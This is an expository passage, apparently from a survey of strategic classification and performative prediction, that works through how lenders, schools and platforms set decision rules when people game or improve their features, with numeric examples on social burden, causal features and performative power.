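In the simplest case c₁ and c₂ are the same function, such as the price of all the books a family owns. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs the price of the extra books, and going down is free. Since applicants choose the cheapest features that a rule accepts, any rule admits everyone who can afford those features. The lender can therefore replace it with a cutoff on c₂ without doing any worse. The algorithm finds the highest cutoff that each person in the sample would be willing to reach, counts the errors that each of these cutoffs would cause,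 and returns the one with the fewest.

With enough examples, this method comes as close as desired to the highest accuracy any rule can achieve against gaming. It works even when h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn, because gaming blurs the details that make h complicated. The proof gives a conservative sample size of about 1.75 million examples to come within five percentage points of the best accuracy with 95% probability. The best achievable accuracy may also be low. For example, if books were free, any rule based on them would have to accept everybody or nobody.

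Separability is a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. Either a pupil with good grades and no sports record could switch to the reverse profile at no cost, or a pupil with the reverse profile could switch to the first. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even if the lender knows the correct decision for every person. Because of this difficulty, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also studies the weaker goal of finding a local optimum.

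Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled the gaming using rough estimates of what it would cost spammers to change their messages. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with little gaming and substantial errors in the assumed costs.

### When the performative risk is convex

A lender that doesn't know the costs has to search for the optimum. The search is much easier if the performative risk is convex, because any point that no small step can improve is then the best overall. A convex loss doesn't guarantee a convex performative risk, because θ affects both the predictions and the data. For example, −θφ is a straight line in either variable when the other is fixed, but when φ = θ it becomes −θ², which curves downwards.

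Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if the distribution map satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance and ε is at most γ/2β, half the limit for retraining. Mixture dominance requires that any fixed model's loss on the data caused by a weighted average of θ and θ′ be no higher than the same weighted average of its losses on the data caused by θ and the data caused by θ′. The biased coin satisfies this condition, and its limit on ε is ½, the value at which the coefficient 1 − 2ε in its performative risk reaches zero.

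The performative risk can be convex even when the response is strong. In the earlier example, where the outcome is y = 1 + 2θ and the loss is (y − θ)², retraining diverges. But the performative risk is (1 + θ)², which is convex with its minimum at θ = −1, so direct optimisation will find it. Miller and colleagues show that the performative risk can be convex at any strength of response when deployment shifts or stretches the data in proportion to θ. One of their examples is an election forecast that moves the final vote margin by an amount linear in θ.

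In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) use assumptions about people's costs to show that the learner's loss is convex in the classifier's weights, w. For their main result, they assume that the cost is convex, depends only on the change a person makes, and grows as a power greater than one of the size of that change. For example, if the cost is half the squared distance, the best response is x′ = x + w, so an applicant's score rises from ⟨w, x⟩ to ⟨w, x⟩ + ‖w‖², which is convex in w. For an unqualified applicant, a higher score means a higher loss, and the loss is also convex. This argument fails for a qualified applicant, because a higher score lowers the loss. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only unqualified applicants respond.

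### Learning the response from deployments

#### Following the performative gradient

If the performative risk is convex, the learner can follow its slope downhill. The slope has two parts: the effect of changing the predictions while the data stay fixed, and the effect of the resulting change in the data. Gradient-based retraining uses only the first part. At the coin's stable model, θ = 0.25, the first part is zero but the second is −0.1, so a slightly larger θ would lower the performative risk. The two parts cancel at θ = 0.33.

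*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates the second part by comparing past deployments. When the coin's θ rises from 0.20 to 0.25, repayment in the +1 group rises from 74% to 75%, or by 0.2 per unit of θ. For a model that predicts 75%, the expected loss falls by 0.5 per unit of the repayment rate. Multiplying 0.2 by −0.5 gives the −0.1. In one of the paper's examples, gradient-based retraining settles at twice the optimal θ, where the performative risk is no lower than at θ = 0.

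The method assumes the data have a known general shape, such as a bell curve whose centre moves. It also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which makes it impractical for large models. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the method to populations that take time to adapt.

#### Assuming a formula for the response

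Instead of estimating slopes, a learner can assume a formula for the distribution map with a few unknown numbers, fit those numbers to data, and calculate the optimum as if the formula were true. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study what happens when the formula is wrong. In their procedure, the learner deploys a range of randomly chosen models, fits the formula to the resulting data and then finds the best model by computation alone. They prove that

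PR(chosen model) − PR(optimal model) ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk the best-fitting formula predicts. The statistical error comes from fitting the formula to limited data. The factor of 2 arises because the learner may underestimate the risk of the model it chooses and overestimate the risk of the best one.

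More data don't reduce the misspecification error, but about four times as many records will halve the statistical error. For a method that assumes no formula, Lin and Zrnic quote a rate at which halving the error takes about a thousand times as many records when the model has nine parameters. An imperfect formula can therefore be the better choice for any amount of data a lender is likely to have.

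In one of their examples, a forecaster publishes a probability θ for an event, and the publication changes the event's true probability to ½ + 0.1θ + 0.2θ² (the numbers are chosen for illustration). The forecaster wrongly assumes ½ + bθ. With unlimited data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit is b = 0.25, which gives a plug-in forecast of 0.75, while the optimal forecast is 1. This error raises the performative risk from 0.200 to 0.219, an increase well within the bound of 0.1. If the coefficient on θ² is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the plug-in forecast differs from the optimum by less than 0.001.

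A lender that underestimates gaming accepts unqualified applicants, whereas one that overestimates it rejects qualified ones, so the harm depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. Suppose the lender sets its cutoff at 650 because it expects applicants to add up to 50 points, but they add no more than 20. It then rejects the 300 qualified applicants with true scores between 600 and 630. If it had ignored gaming and kept the cutoff at 600, it would have accepted 200 unqualified applicants instead. The higher cutoff produces fewer errors only if applicants can add more than 25 points.

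Lin and Zrnic's simulations agree with the theory. When real costs grew with the 2.5th or third power of the change but the formula assumed they grew with the square, the method still converged quickly, but to a suboptimal model. They warn that the method may be of limited use to a learner who knows very little about how people respond, and that a coarse formula may misrepresent some demographic groups. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a bound on the distance between the plug-in model and the optimal one, provided that the true or estimated performative risk is strongly convex.

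#### Trying models out

A learner can also deploy different models and observe how people respond, without starting from a formula for their behaviour. Each poor model does harm while it is in use, so researchers measure these methods by their regret, the total extra loss compared with using the best model throughout.

In the setting of Dong and colleagues, the lender knows neither the applicants' costs nor their true features. In each round, it deploys a set of weights, sees the features one applicant presents, and then learns the correct label. The lender is judged against the best single set of weights, taking into account how the same people would have responded to those weights. Because the loss is convex, the lender can make small random changes to the weights and use the resulting losses to estimate which direction reduces the loss. Qualified applicants speed up the search because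 their features don't depend on the rule, so the lender can calculate how other weights would have scored them.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) avoids the need for convexity by using the whole dataset that each deployment provides. The learner can evaluate every other model on this dataset, and the only unknown is how far the data would move if it deployed one of those models instead. Sensitivity limits that movement, so the performative risk of θ′ can differ from its risk on the data from θ by at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖, where L again bounds how fast the loss changes with the data.

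For the coin, with θ between −½ and ½, L is 1 and ε is 0.2. Suppose the lender has deployed θ = 0.25 and observed a loss of 0.1875. On the same data, a model at distance d from the deployed one has a loss of 0.1875 + d², and deploying it could lower this by at most 0.2d. If d is more than 0.2, the model can't do better than the one already deployed. A single deployment rules out every θ below 0.05 or above 0.45. The lender needs to know an upper limit on ε, but not how people respond.

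The method learns almost as fast as ordinary supervised learning when ε is small, but it can be very slow when ε is large. The guaranteed gap to the optimum shrinks as T^(−1/(d+2)) after T deployments, where d now measures how many models are nearly optimal and is at most the number of parameters. With d = 2, halving the gap takes 16 times as many deployments. A website could go from 10 deployments to 160 within months, but a lender that revises its model every quarter would need almost forty years.

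### What qualified people pay

With a cutoff of 650, the lender makes perfect decisions, the same ones it would make with a cutoff of 600 if nobody could game their score. But qualified applicants with true scores below 650 must spend something to reach the cutoff. Someone with a true score of 630 spends 0.4, and someone at 600 spends 1, the full value of acceptance, leaving no net gain.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the **social burden** of a rule as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted. They assume that looking more likely to repay has a cost that grows with the size of the change, and that looking less likely to repay has no cost. Under this assumption, they prove that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden. As the cutoff rises, accuracy increases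 up to the Stackelberg equilibrium and then falls, while the burden keeps increasing.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only what qualified people actually spend. The invented example shows how the two measures differ:

| Cutoff | Unqualified accepted | Qualified rejected | Social burden | Average cost actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
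| 625 | 250 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 650 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 675 | 0 | 250 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

At 675, a quarter of the qualified applicants give up. They spend nothing, so actual spending leaves out their loss, but the social burden includes it.

The last gains in accuracy place the greatest burden on qualified people. Near 600, raising the cutoff by a point excludes ten unqualified people and burdens almost no one else. Near 650, it still excludes ten, but it adds 0.02 to the burden on each of 500 qualified people, a total equal to the value of ten acceptances. Milli and colleagues conclude that institutions should often choose a cutoff between the two extremes. Their example is an aid organisation after a disaster, which must avoid giving its resources to people who game the rule, though those in real need may be the least able to meet a stricter test. They also prove that, under mild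 conditions, the Nash equilibria form a range with the Stackelberg cutoff at its top, as the cutoffs from 625 to 650 do here. An institution that picks a lower cutoff in that range still has a rule that fits its own data, and it places a smaller burden on qualified people.

The case for 650 also depends on qualified people gaming their scores. Dong and colleagues point out that a spam filter designed this way may be accurate only if legitimate senders rewrite their emails to get past it. Suppose that in the lending example only the unqualified game. At 600, the lender accepts 500 of them. At 650, it accepts none of them but rejects the 500 qualified applicants with scores between 600 and 650. Any cutoff in between also produces 500 errors, so anticipating the response no longer improves accuracy. This is the other reason Dong and colleagues model only the unqualified as strategic. Where people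 are still learning to game a rule, Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cutoff gradually, so that it doesn't rise faster than applicants adapt.

### Unequal costs

The burden also falls unevenly when some people can change their features more easily than others. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, consider two groups, A and B, where changes cost B more. The institution knows the costs but has to use the same rule for both groups. When there is one score, or several features with linear costs, they prove that the only errors any sensible rule makes are accepting unqualified members of A and rejecting qualified members of B. It makes both kinds of error unless it classifies one group perfectly.

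Suppose the 2,000 applicants are split evenly between groups A and B, with the same spread of scores in each, and raising a score by one point costs 0.02 in A and 0.04 in B. Members of A raise their scores by up to 50 points and members of B by up to 25, so the ideal cutoff is 650 for A and 625 for B. At 640, the lender accepts 50 unqualified members of A and rejects 75 qualified members of B. That makes 125 errors, and every cutoff from 625 to 650 gives the same total. The lender could therefore choose 625 and reject no qualified person without making more errors overall, but it will prefer 650 if wrongly accepting someone costs it more than wrongly rejecting someone.

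Milli and colleagues show that raising a cutoff can burden one group more even when improving a score costs everyone the same, if qualified members of that group start with lower scores. In 301,536 American credit scores, they found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They assume that each point costs every applicant the same amount. Whatever that amount is, raising the cutoff increases the burden on creditworthy Black applicants by more than on creditworthy white applicants.

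Hu and colleagues found cases in which a subsidy meant to help the disadvantaged group benefits only the institution and leaves both groups worse off. This can happen in the lending example. Suppose the lender uses a cutoff of 625 and then pays half of B's costs, so that a point costs everyone 0.02. The best cutoff is now 650 for both groups, which eliminates the lender's 125 errors. Members of A face a higher cutoff at the same cost per point. Members of B pay less per point but need more points. Someone in B with a true score of 610 used to spend 0.6 and now spends 0.8, and someone at 625 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.5. The subsidy gets no one else in B accepted, because the lender already accepted all the qualified members.

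The result depends on what the subsidy pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models applicants who can either manipulate their features or take up recourse, which means making the changes that the institution recommends to those it rejects. The subsidy lowers the cost of recourse but not the cost of manipulation. In that model, large enough subsidies narrow the gap between groups and can also benefit the institution.

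## Modelling what causes the outcome

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts an applicant who raises their credit score by changing how they spend on different credit cards with one who raises it by taking a money-management course. If a lender's model rewarded only the course, which may help people repay, scores and repayment would rise together, and the model would stay accurate as people responded. To build such a model, the lender first has to find out which features affect repayment.

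### Relations that survive a change of policy

Economists faced the same problem when governments used large statistical models to choose policies. In a 1976 paper, the economist Robert Lucas argued that these models could not predict the effects of a new policy, because economists had fitted them to decisions people made under the old one. The standard illustration is the Phillips curve, the historical pattern of low unemployment when inflation was high. If a government permanently raises inflation to create jobs, firms come to expect the inflation and change their hiring, and the pattern can disappear. Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had made similar arguments decades earlier, but Lucas directed his at the models then in use.

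His remedy was to model what the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences, technology and limited resources, and to work out from these what people would do under the new policy. Economists call a relation structural if it stays the same when the policy changes. Strategic classification uses this approach when it derives people's responses from costs and benefits that don't depend on the model. The approach fails if a policy changes people's preferences.

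The critique also applies to anyone who chooses a model of human behaviour by its predictive accuracy. Suppose a video site always tops its page with the clip it predicts a visitor will like best, and is usually right. One model assumes that visitors click on what they like, and another that they click on whatever is at the top. Both fit the site's records equally well, and more records collected under the same ordering won't show which is right. If the site reverses the order, the first model predicts that clicks will move down the page with the clips, while the second predicts that they will stay at the top. Accuracy on past data therefore supports a model only for policies similar to the one that produced the data.

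### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, apply this reasoning to classifiers. They define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before.

If I(f) is positive, f encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this contribute more, which improves them if contributing makes people better engineers, but only creates extra work for them if good engineers simply tend to contribute more. The company's past data may look the same in both cases.

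"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that any procedure for reliably finding classifiers that encourage people to improve could also determine which variables cause which. The proof uses such a procedure to test the direction of causation between variables.

1. Take two variables, A and B, where one is known to affect the other directly but the direction is unknown. Treat B as the outcome, and suppose that people can change A for free but find it too costly to change anything else.
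2. Run the procedure to find a classifier that raises the average of B.
3. If A causes B, such a classifier exists and the procedure returns it. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the procedure reports failure.

Repeating the test for every linked pair gives all the directions. Statisticians generally can't recover these directions from observational data alone, so a successful designer must have learned them from another source, such as an experiment or prior knowledge. The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that raises its effect on average, which is true in many standard models but not all. Miller, Milli and Hardt stress that they have shown only that solving the problem involves causal reasoning, not that it is unsolvable.

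They prove a similar result about costs. The earlier finding that more accurate rules place a higher burden on qualified people depends on the assumption that a change costs something only if it makes a person look more likely to repay. In the causal version, a change costs something only if it makes repayment more likely. Anyone who could construct such a cost function from data could identify which features cause repayment by checking which changes cost nothing.

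A designer is sometimes right to keep a feature that doesn't cause the outcome. In one example, a feature X causes the outcome Y, which in turn causes Z, and the classifier uses only Z. People can raise Z directly, but if raising X and Z together takes less effort than raising Z alone, they raise both and Y improves. A test score, for instance, doesn't cause skill, but rewarding it encourages people to study if studying is the easiest way to score well.

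### Which kinds of effort a score can induce

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when this happens. In their main example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework scores but not how the student earned them. The student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

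If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. The same is true for any weight on the test between a third and two thirds. Studying is never the fastest way to raise either score, but it raises both. A review site could use the same idea by ranking restaurants on both ratings and visits, since a restaurant can pay for either one but better food improves both.

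The method stops working if studying raises scores too slowly. If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score, the student can gain the same points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over. No grading rule that rewards higher scores will then make the student study. In general, an evaluator can get someone to put all their effort into one activity exactly when no mix of other activities raises every score at least as much with less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if some rule that rewards higher scores can produce a given pattern of effort, then a weighted sum of the scores can too.

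The evaluator has to know how each activity affects the scores, which Miller, Milli and Hardt count as causal knowledge. The result about weighted sums also covers only one student. Ahmadi and colleagues note that later work found more complicated rules can do better when students differ in how effectively they convert effort into scores.

### A proxy that predicts well until people respond

An invented example shows what a lender gains and loses by using only causes. Suppose that

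y = x₁ + u and x₂ = u + noise,

where x₁, u and the noise are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Here y measures repayment, x₁ is savings and u is how careful a person is, which the lender can't see. The last feature, x₂, is a record of paying phone bills on time. It reflects carefulness, but anyone can improve it by setting up an automatic payment, which doesn't make them more careful. It is a proxy: it helps to predict the outcome but doesn't affect it.

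The best fit to the original data is x₁ + ½x₂, with an average squared error of 0.5. The weight on x₂ is ½ because half the variance of x₂ comes from u. A model that uses only x₁ leaves out u and has an error of 1.

Now let everyone raise each feature by ε times its weight, as in the credit simulation. Savings rise by ε, and so does repayment, which both models predict correctly. The proxy rises by 0.5ε, which adds 0.25ε to the prediction and nothing to repayment. The error of the model with both features is therefore

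0.5 + (0.25ε)² = 0.5 + ε²/16,

and it exceeds 1 once ε is above about 2.8. By then everyone has raised x₂ by a full standard deviation, so the proxy remains useful under quite heavy gaming. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, prove that the error splits like this in linear models whenever people's changes are uncorrelated with their original features. One part is the error on the original population, and the other is the error in predicting how people's changes affect the outcome.

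If everyone games by the same amount, the lender can correct for it by subtracting a constant from every prediction, but this doesn't work when some people can game more easily than others. Suppose half of the borrowers can't change x₂ and the other half respond to its weight with ε = 6, while everyone still responds equally on x₁. Even after the lender corrects the average, predictions are 0.75 too high for borrowers who can change x₂ and 0.75 too low for those who can't. This raises the error by 0.56, to 1.06.

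The lender could also put less weight on x₂. With weight w on x₂, the error after people respond is (1 − w)² + w² + 9w⁴, which gives:

| How the lender sets the weight on x₂ | Weight | Error before people respond | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the original data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Repeated retraining | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Lowest performative risk | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Causal feature only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

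A causal model gives up accuracy in this example. However strongly people respond, the lender does better with a small weight on the proxy x₂ than with none, because that weight captures part of u while giving people little reason to game x₂. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents a learning algorithm for data with causal, non-causal and unobserved features. The algorithm accounts for both how people change their features and how those changes affect outcomes.

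The model that uses only x₁ loses accuracy, but its error is 1 whatever ε is, so the lender can rely on it without knowing how people will respond. It also gives nobody a reason to spend effort on x₂.

### Deployments as experiments

A lender that doesn't know the causes can learn about them by changing its rule, since each new rule gives people a reason to change different features. Shavit and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding the linear rule that improves outcomes most. The lender first publishes a rule that rewards no feature and records the average outcome. It then rewards one feature at a time and measures how much the average rises. The final rule weights each feature in proportion to the rise it produced. In the invented example, rewarding x₁ alone raises average repayment by ε and rewarding x₂ alone doesn't raise it, so the procedure puts all the weight on x₁.

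With d features, this takes d + 1 rounds. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that the lender's predictions are much less accurate during the experiment, and that the method suits outcomes that appear quickly. With ten features and loans that take two years to assess, running the rounds one after another would take 22 years. The lender could instead test the rules at once on different groups of applicants, but similar people would then face different rules.

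Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, show that ordinary retraining can sometimes identify the features that cause the outcome. In their example, a university's records show that applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day both predict success. If the admissions formula rewards expensive cars, families rent them, cars stop predicting success, and the next formula gives them less weight. Rewarding grades leads students to work harder at school and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

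Retraining can only reveal the effects of features that people have tried to change. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + 2x₂, everyone starts with zero in both features, and both are equally hard to change. If the first rule favours x₁, everyone raises x₁, and the data provide no information about x₂. A standard regression method, which chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, sets the weight on x₂ to zero, so nobody ever raises x₂, although doing so would improve the outcome twice as much. Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by putting a large weight on features that nobody has changed yet. They prefer retraining to testing one feature at a time because a bank may not want to ignore most of what it knows about a borrower. But their solution may also require a bank to reward a feature heavily before the bank has any evidence that the feature matters.

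Their proof also assumes that no unseen cause of the outcome is correlated with the features. In the invented example, carefulness is such a cause, and retraining on the latest data leaves a weight of a third on a feature that has no effect. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) handles unseen causes by using changes in the rule as an instrument, which is something that shifts a feature but is unrelated to the unseen causes. Suppose the lender assigns one random group of applicants a rule with weight ½ on x₂ and another group a rule with weight 0. With the responses described above, the average of x₂ is 1.5 higher in the first group, but average repayment is the same in both. Carefulness doesn't depend on which rule applies, so x₂ must have no effect on repayment.

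Unseen causes can even make it harmful to reward a true cause. In a car-insurance example, Shavit and colleagues suppose that holding a motorcycle licence makes drivers safer, but that learning to ride to get one also makes them more reckless. The licence itself lowers accident costs by one unit, while the recklessness raises them by two. They also suppose that owning a new car has no direct effect on safety, but that people who buy one drive more carefully to protect it. An insurer that correctly estimated the direct effect of each feature would reward the licence and ignore the car. Shavit and colleagues' procedure would avoid this mistake because it measures how accidents change when people respond to the reward.

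### When the prediction itself is a cause

In the interest-rate example, the prediction changes the outcome directly and the borrower's features stay the same. To compare models before deploying them, a lender needs to know the average outcome for people with features x if it gave them the prediction ŷ. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when existing records are enough to estimate that average.

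A lender generally can't separate the effect of its predictions on repayment from the effect of the features, even if it has stored every prediction, because most models give everyone with the same features the same prediction. In the coin example, the lender deploys θ = 0.2 and sees 74% of the +1 group repay, so it knows that μ + 0.2ε = 0.24. The values used earlier, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, fit these data, but μ = 0.24 with no feedback and μ = 0.14 with ε = 0.5 fit them equally well. The optimal model would be θ = 0.33 in the first case, 0.24 in the second and 0.5, the most extreme forecast possible, in the third.

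Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records do contain the answer.

- **The predictions are partly random**, for example because the lender adds noise to protect privacy. If some members of the +1 group get a forecast of 70% and others 80%, and they repay 74% and 76% of the time, then ten points of forecast add two points of repayment, so ε = 0.2.
- **The predictions come in steps.** If a lender rounds its scores, people with almost identical features can get different predictions, and a jump in outcomes between them shows the effect of the prediction.
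- **The deployed model is more complicated than the real relation between features and outcomes.** Its predictions then rise and fall in ways that the features alone can't explain, and if outcomes follow them, the predictions must be responsible.

In these situations, the lender can train an ordinary model with the old prediction as an extra input, then use it to estimate what would happen under a new model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found in experiments that this works when their conditions hold. The method requires the lender to record its prediction for each person. It also assumes that the predictions don't change people's features, and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else.

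### Causes that people can fake

A feature can cause the outcome and still be open to gaming. Exam scores may measure something that matters, but students can raise them by cheating as well as by studying. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes models that divide features into causes and proxies. This division doesn't account for cheating on a feature that is a cause. Bechavod and colleagues point out that cheating also doesn't help a learner find causes, because a faked change never affects the outcome.

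*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) distinguishes between actions instead of features. In its model, people can raise the same score by manipulating it or by improving. Manipulation takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score more. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't, and that the stricter threshold leads unqualified people to improve.

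The 2,000 loan applicants from the cutoff game illustrate the effect. Assume that faking adds up to 20 points and costs 0.2, while real improvement adds up to 50 points, costs 0.5 and makes the applicant qualified. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh let the gains vary at random, but fixed gains are enough to show why the threshold matters.

| Cutoff | Unqualified applicants who fake and get in | Unqualified applicants who improve and get in | Qualified applicants who have to spend something |
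|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| 620 | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| 650 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

With a cutoff of 600, unqualified applicants within 20 points of it fake because that is easier than improving. With a cutoff of 620, faking isn't enough for anyone below 600, so those who can reach the cutoff have to improve. The applicants who still fake are already qualified, and the lender loses nothing by accepting them. A cutoff of 650 is just as accurate, but no one who started out unqualified can reach it. Ahmadi and colleagues similarly note that, in their own model, raising the cutoff enough to defeat gaming can classify everyone correctly while giving up good loans to people who could have become qualified.

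A stricter cutoff encourages improvement here only because improving raises scores more than faking does. If faking were easier and raised scores just as much, nobody would improve at any cutoff. The lender would then have to find another feature that faking doesn't raise, just as the teacher counts homework as well as the test.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also found that rules meant to make decisions fair can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. In simulations based on American credit-score statistics, this could happen when a firm equalised decision rates between groups without anticipating how people would respond. A firm that anticipated the response could equalise the rates and preserve the incentive.

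All of these designs depend on what people know. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people with incomplete information about the classifier or about which features affect which others. Even with complete information, finding a classifier that induces the desired effort can be computationally difficult. With incomplete information, the designer also has to model what people believe, since an applicant who doesn't realise that a money-management course would raise their score won't take it for that reason.

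## Limiting how far a model can steer people

A lender that rewards borrowers for taking a money-management course changes them, and both sides may benefit. It could also change them in ways that help only itself. Performative risk doesn't distinguish between the two, because it measures only how well predictions match outcomes, not how the outcomes came about. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes a video site that can earn more by learning what viewers like. The site can also reward creators for making consistent videos, so that audiences become easier to predict, or recommend addictive videos to increase viewing. On the view that steering needs limits, low loss is the wrong aim wherever a model can achieve it by changing people in these ways.

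### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering performative risk in one equation. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the data that exist now, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in that loss when deployment moves the data from D(φ) to D(θ). If the bracket is negative, deployment has steered people towards behaviour that the new model predicts better. The equation is true by definition, since the two copies of Risk(θ, D(φ)) cancel. Subtracting it from the old model's performative risk shows where a fall in loss comes from:

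PR(φ) − PR(θ) = [Risk(φ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))] + [Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(θ))].

The first bracket is the gain from learning and the second is the gain from steering. For the biased coin, they come to:

| Change of model | Gain from learning | Gain from steering | Total fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores to static fit (θ from 0 to 0.20) | 0.0400 | 0.0160 | 0.0560 |
| Static fit to stable (0.20 to 0.25) | 0.0015 | 0.0050 | 0.0065 |
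| Stable to optimal (0.25 to 0.33) | −0.0069 | 0.0111 | 0.0042 |

In the last step, steering accounts for the whole drop in loss, since the optimal model fits the existing data worse. Steering also lowers the loss in the first two steps, even though a lender that only retrains isn't trying to steer anyone.

The split between learning and steering depends on the starting point. If the lender went straight from θ = 0 to θ = 0.33, learning would account for 0.022 of the fall and steering for 0.044. If the lender made the same change in three steps, learning would account for 0.035 and steering for 0.032. A rule that limited gains from steering would therefore have to specify which model to compare with.

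### Performative power

A firm can gain from steering only if it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define its **performative power** as

P = sup over f ∈ F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], with the sum taken over all u ∈ U.

- U is the set of participants, such as a video site's viewers, and |U| is their number.
- z(u) is the data of participant u as things stand, for example the hours they spend on a certain kind of video.
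- F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the ranking rules it could deploy.
- z_f(u) is what the data of the same participant would be if the firm took action f.
- dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance.
- sup (supremum) picks out the largest average that any action can produce, or the limit that the averages approach.

Suppose there are only two possible new ranking rules. The first would make half of the viewers watch two more hours of some genre each week and the other half two fewer. The second would make everyone watch one more hour. Then P = 2, because the first rule changes each person's viewing by two hours, even though total viewing of the genre stays the same.

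Unlike the sensitivity ε, P depends on which models the firm may deploy. In the coin example, let z be a borrower's probability of repaying. A lender that now uses θ = 0.25 and could use any θ between −½ and ½ has a power of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. If a regulator allowed only values between 0.20 and 0.33, the lender's power would fall below 0.02, even though borrowers would respond to each change in θ exactly as before.

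Hardt and colleagues prove that low power leaves little to gain from steering. Let θ* be the model that best fits the data from some earlier deployment φ, and let L again bound how fast the loss changes with the data. Then

PR(θ*) ≤ PR(θₒ) + 4LP.

Each model moves the data at most P from where they are now, so the distributions caused by any two models are at most 2P apart. The loss of θ* therefore rises by at most 2LP when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ*). On D(φ), the loss of θ* is no higher than that of the optimal model θₒ. The loss of θₒ falls by at most 2LP when the data move from D(φ) to D(θₒ). Once each model is deployed, the loss of θ* therefore exceeds that of θₒ by at most 4LP. A firm with no power can do no better than learn from existing data, much as a small seller has to accept the market price. But a firm that can do no better than this may still have power, because it may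 be able to move people without lowering its loss.

### Competition and people's alternatives

Hardt and colleagues use strategic classification to study what gives a firm this power. The most people will spend on changing their features is the difference between the value of the firm's service to them and the value of their best alternative. In the earlier lending example, applicants will raise their scores by as much as 50 points to get a loan worth 1. If they can get a loan worth 0.6 elsewhere, they will spend at most 0.4, which is enough to raise their scores by 20 points, and the most accurate cutoff falls from 650 to 620.

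A firm that can set a separate rule for each person has more power than one that applies the same rule to everyone. With a single cutoff at 650, only the 500 applicants with true scores between 600 and 650 change their scores, and the average change over all 2,000 applicants is about 6 points. With personal cutoffs, the lender could make every applicant add 50 points.

Competition can remove this power altogether. Hardt and colleagues consider two firms that offer the same service, where people choose whichever has the lower threshold and neither firm accepts a loss. Suppose a lender gains 1 from each qualified borrower and loses 2 on each unqualified one. Two lenders will undercut each other until the cutoff reaches 600, where losses on the 500 unqualified borrowers they accept cancel the gains from qualified ones. If one lender then raised its cutoff, its applicants would go to the other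 and present the same scores as before. If it lowered its cutoff, it would lose money. Each lender therefore has zero power, meaning that it cannot change how much people game by acting alone, but unqualified applicants still raise their scores to reach 600.

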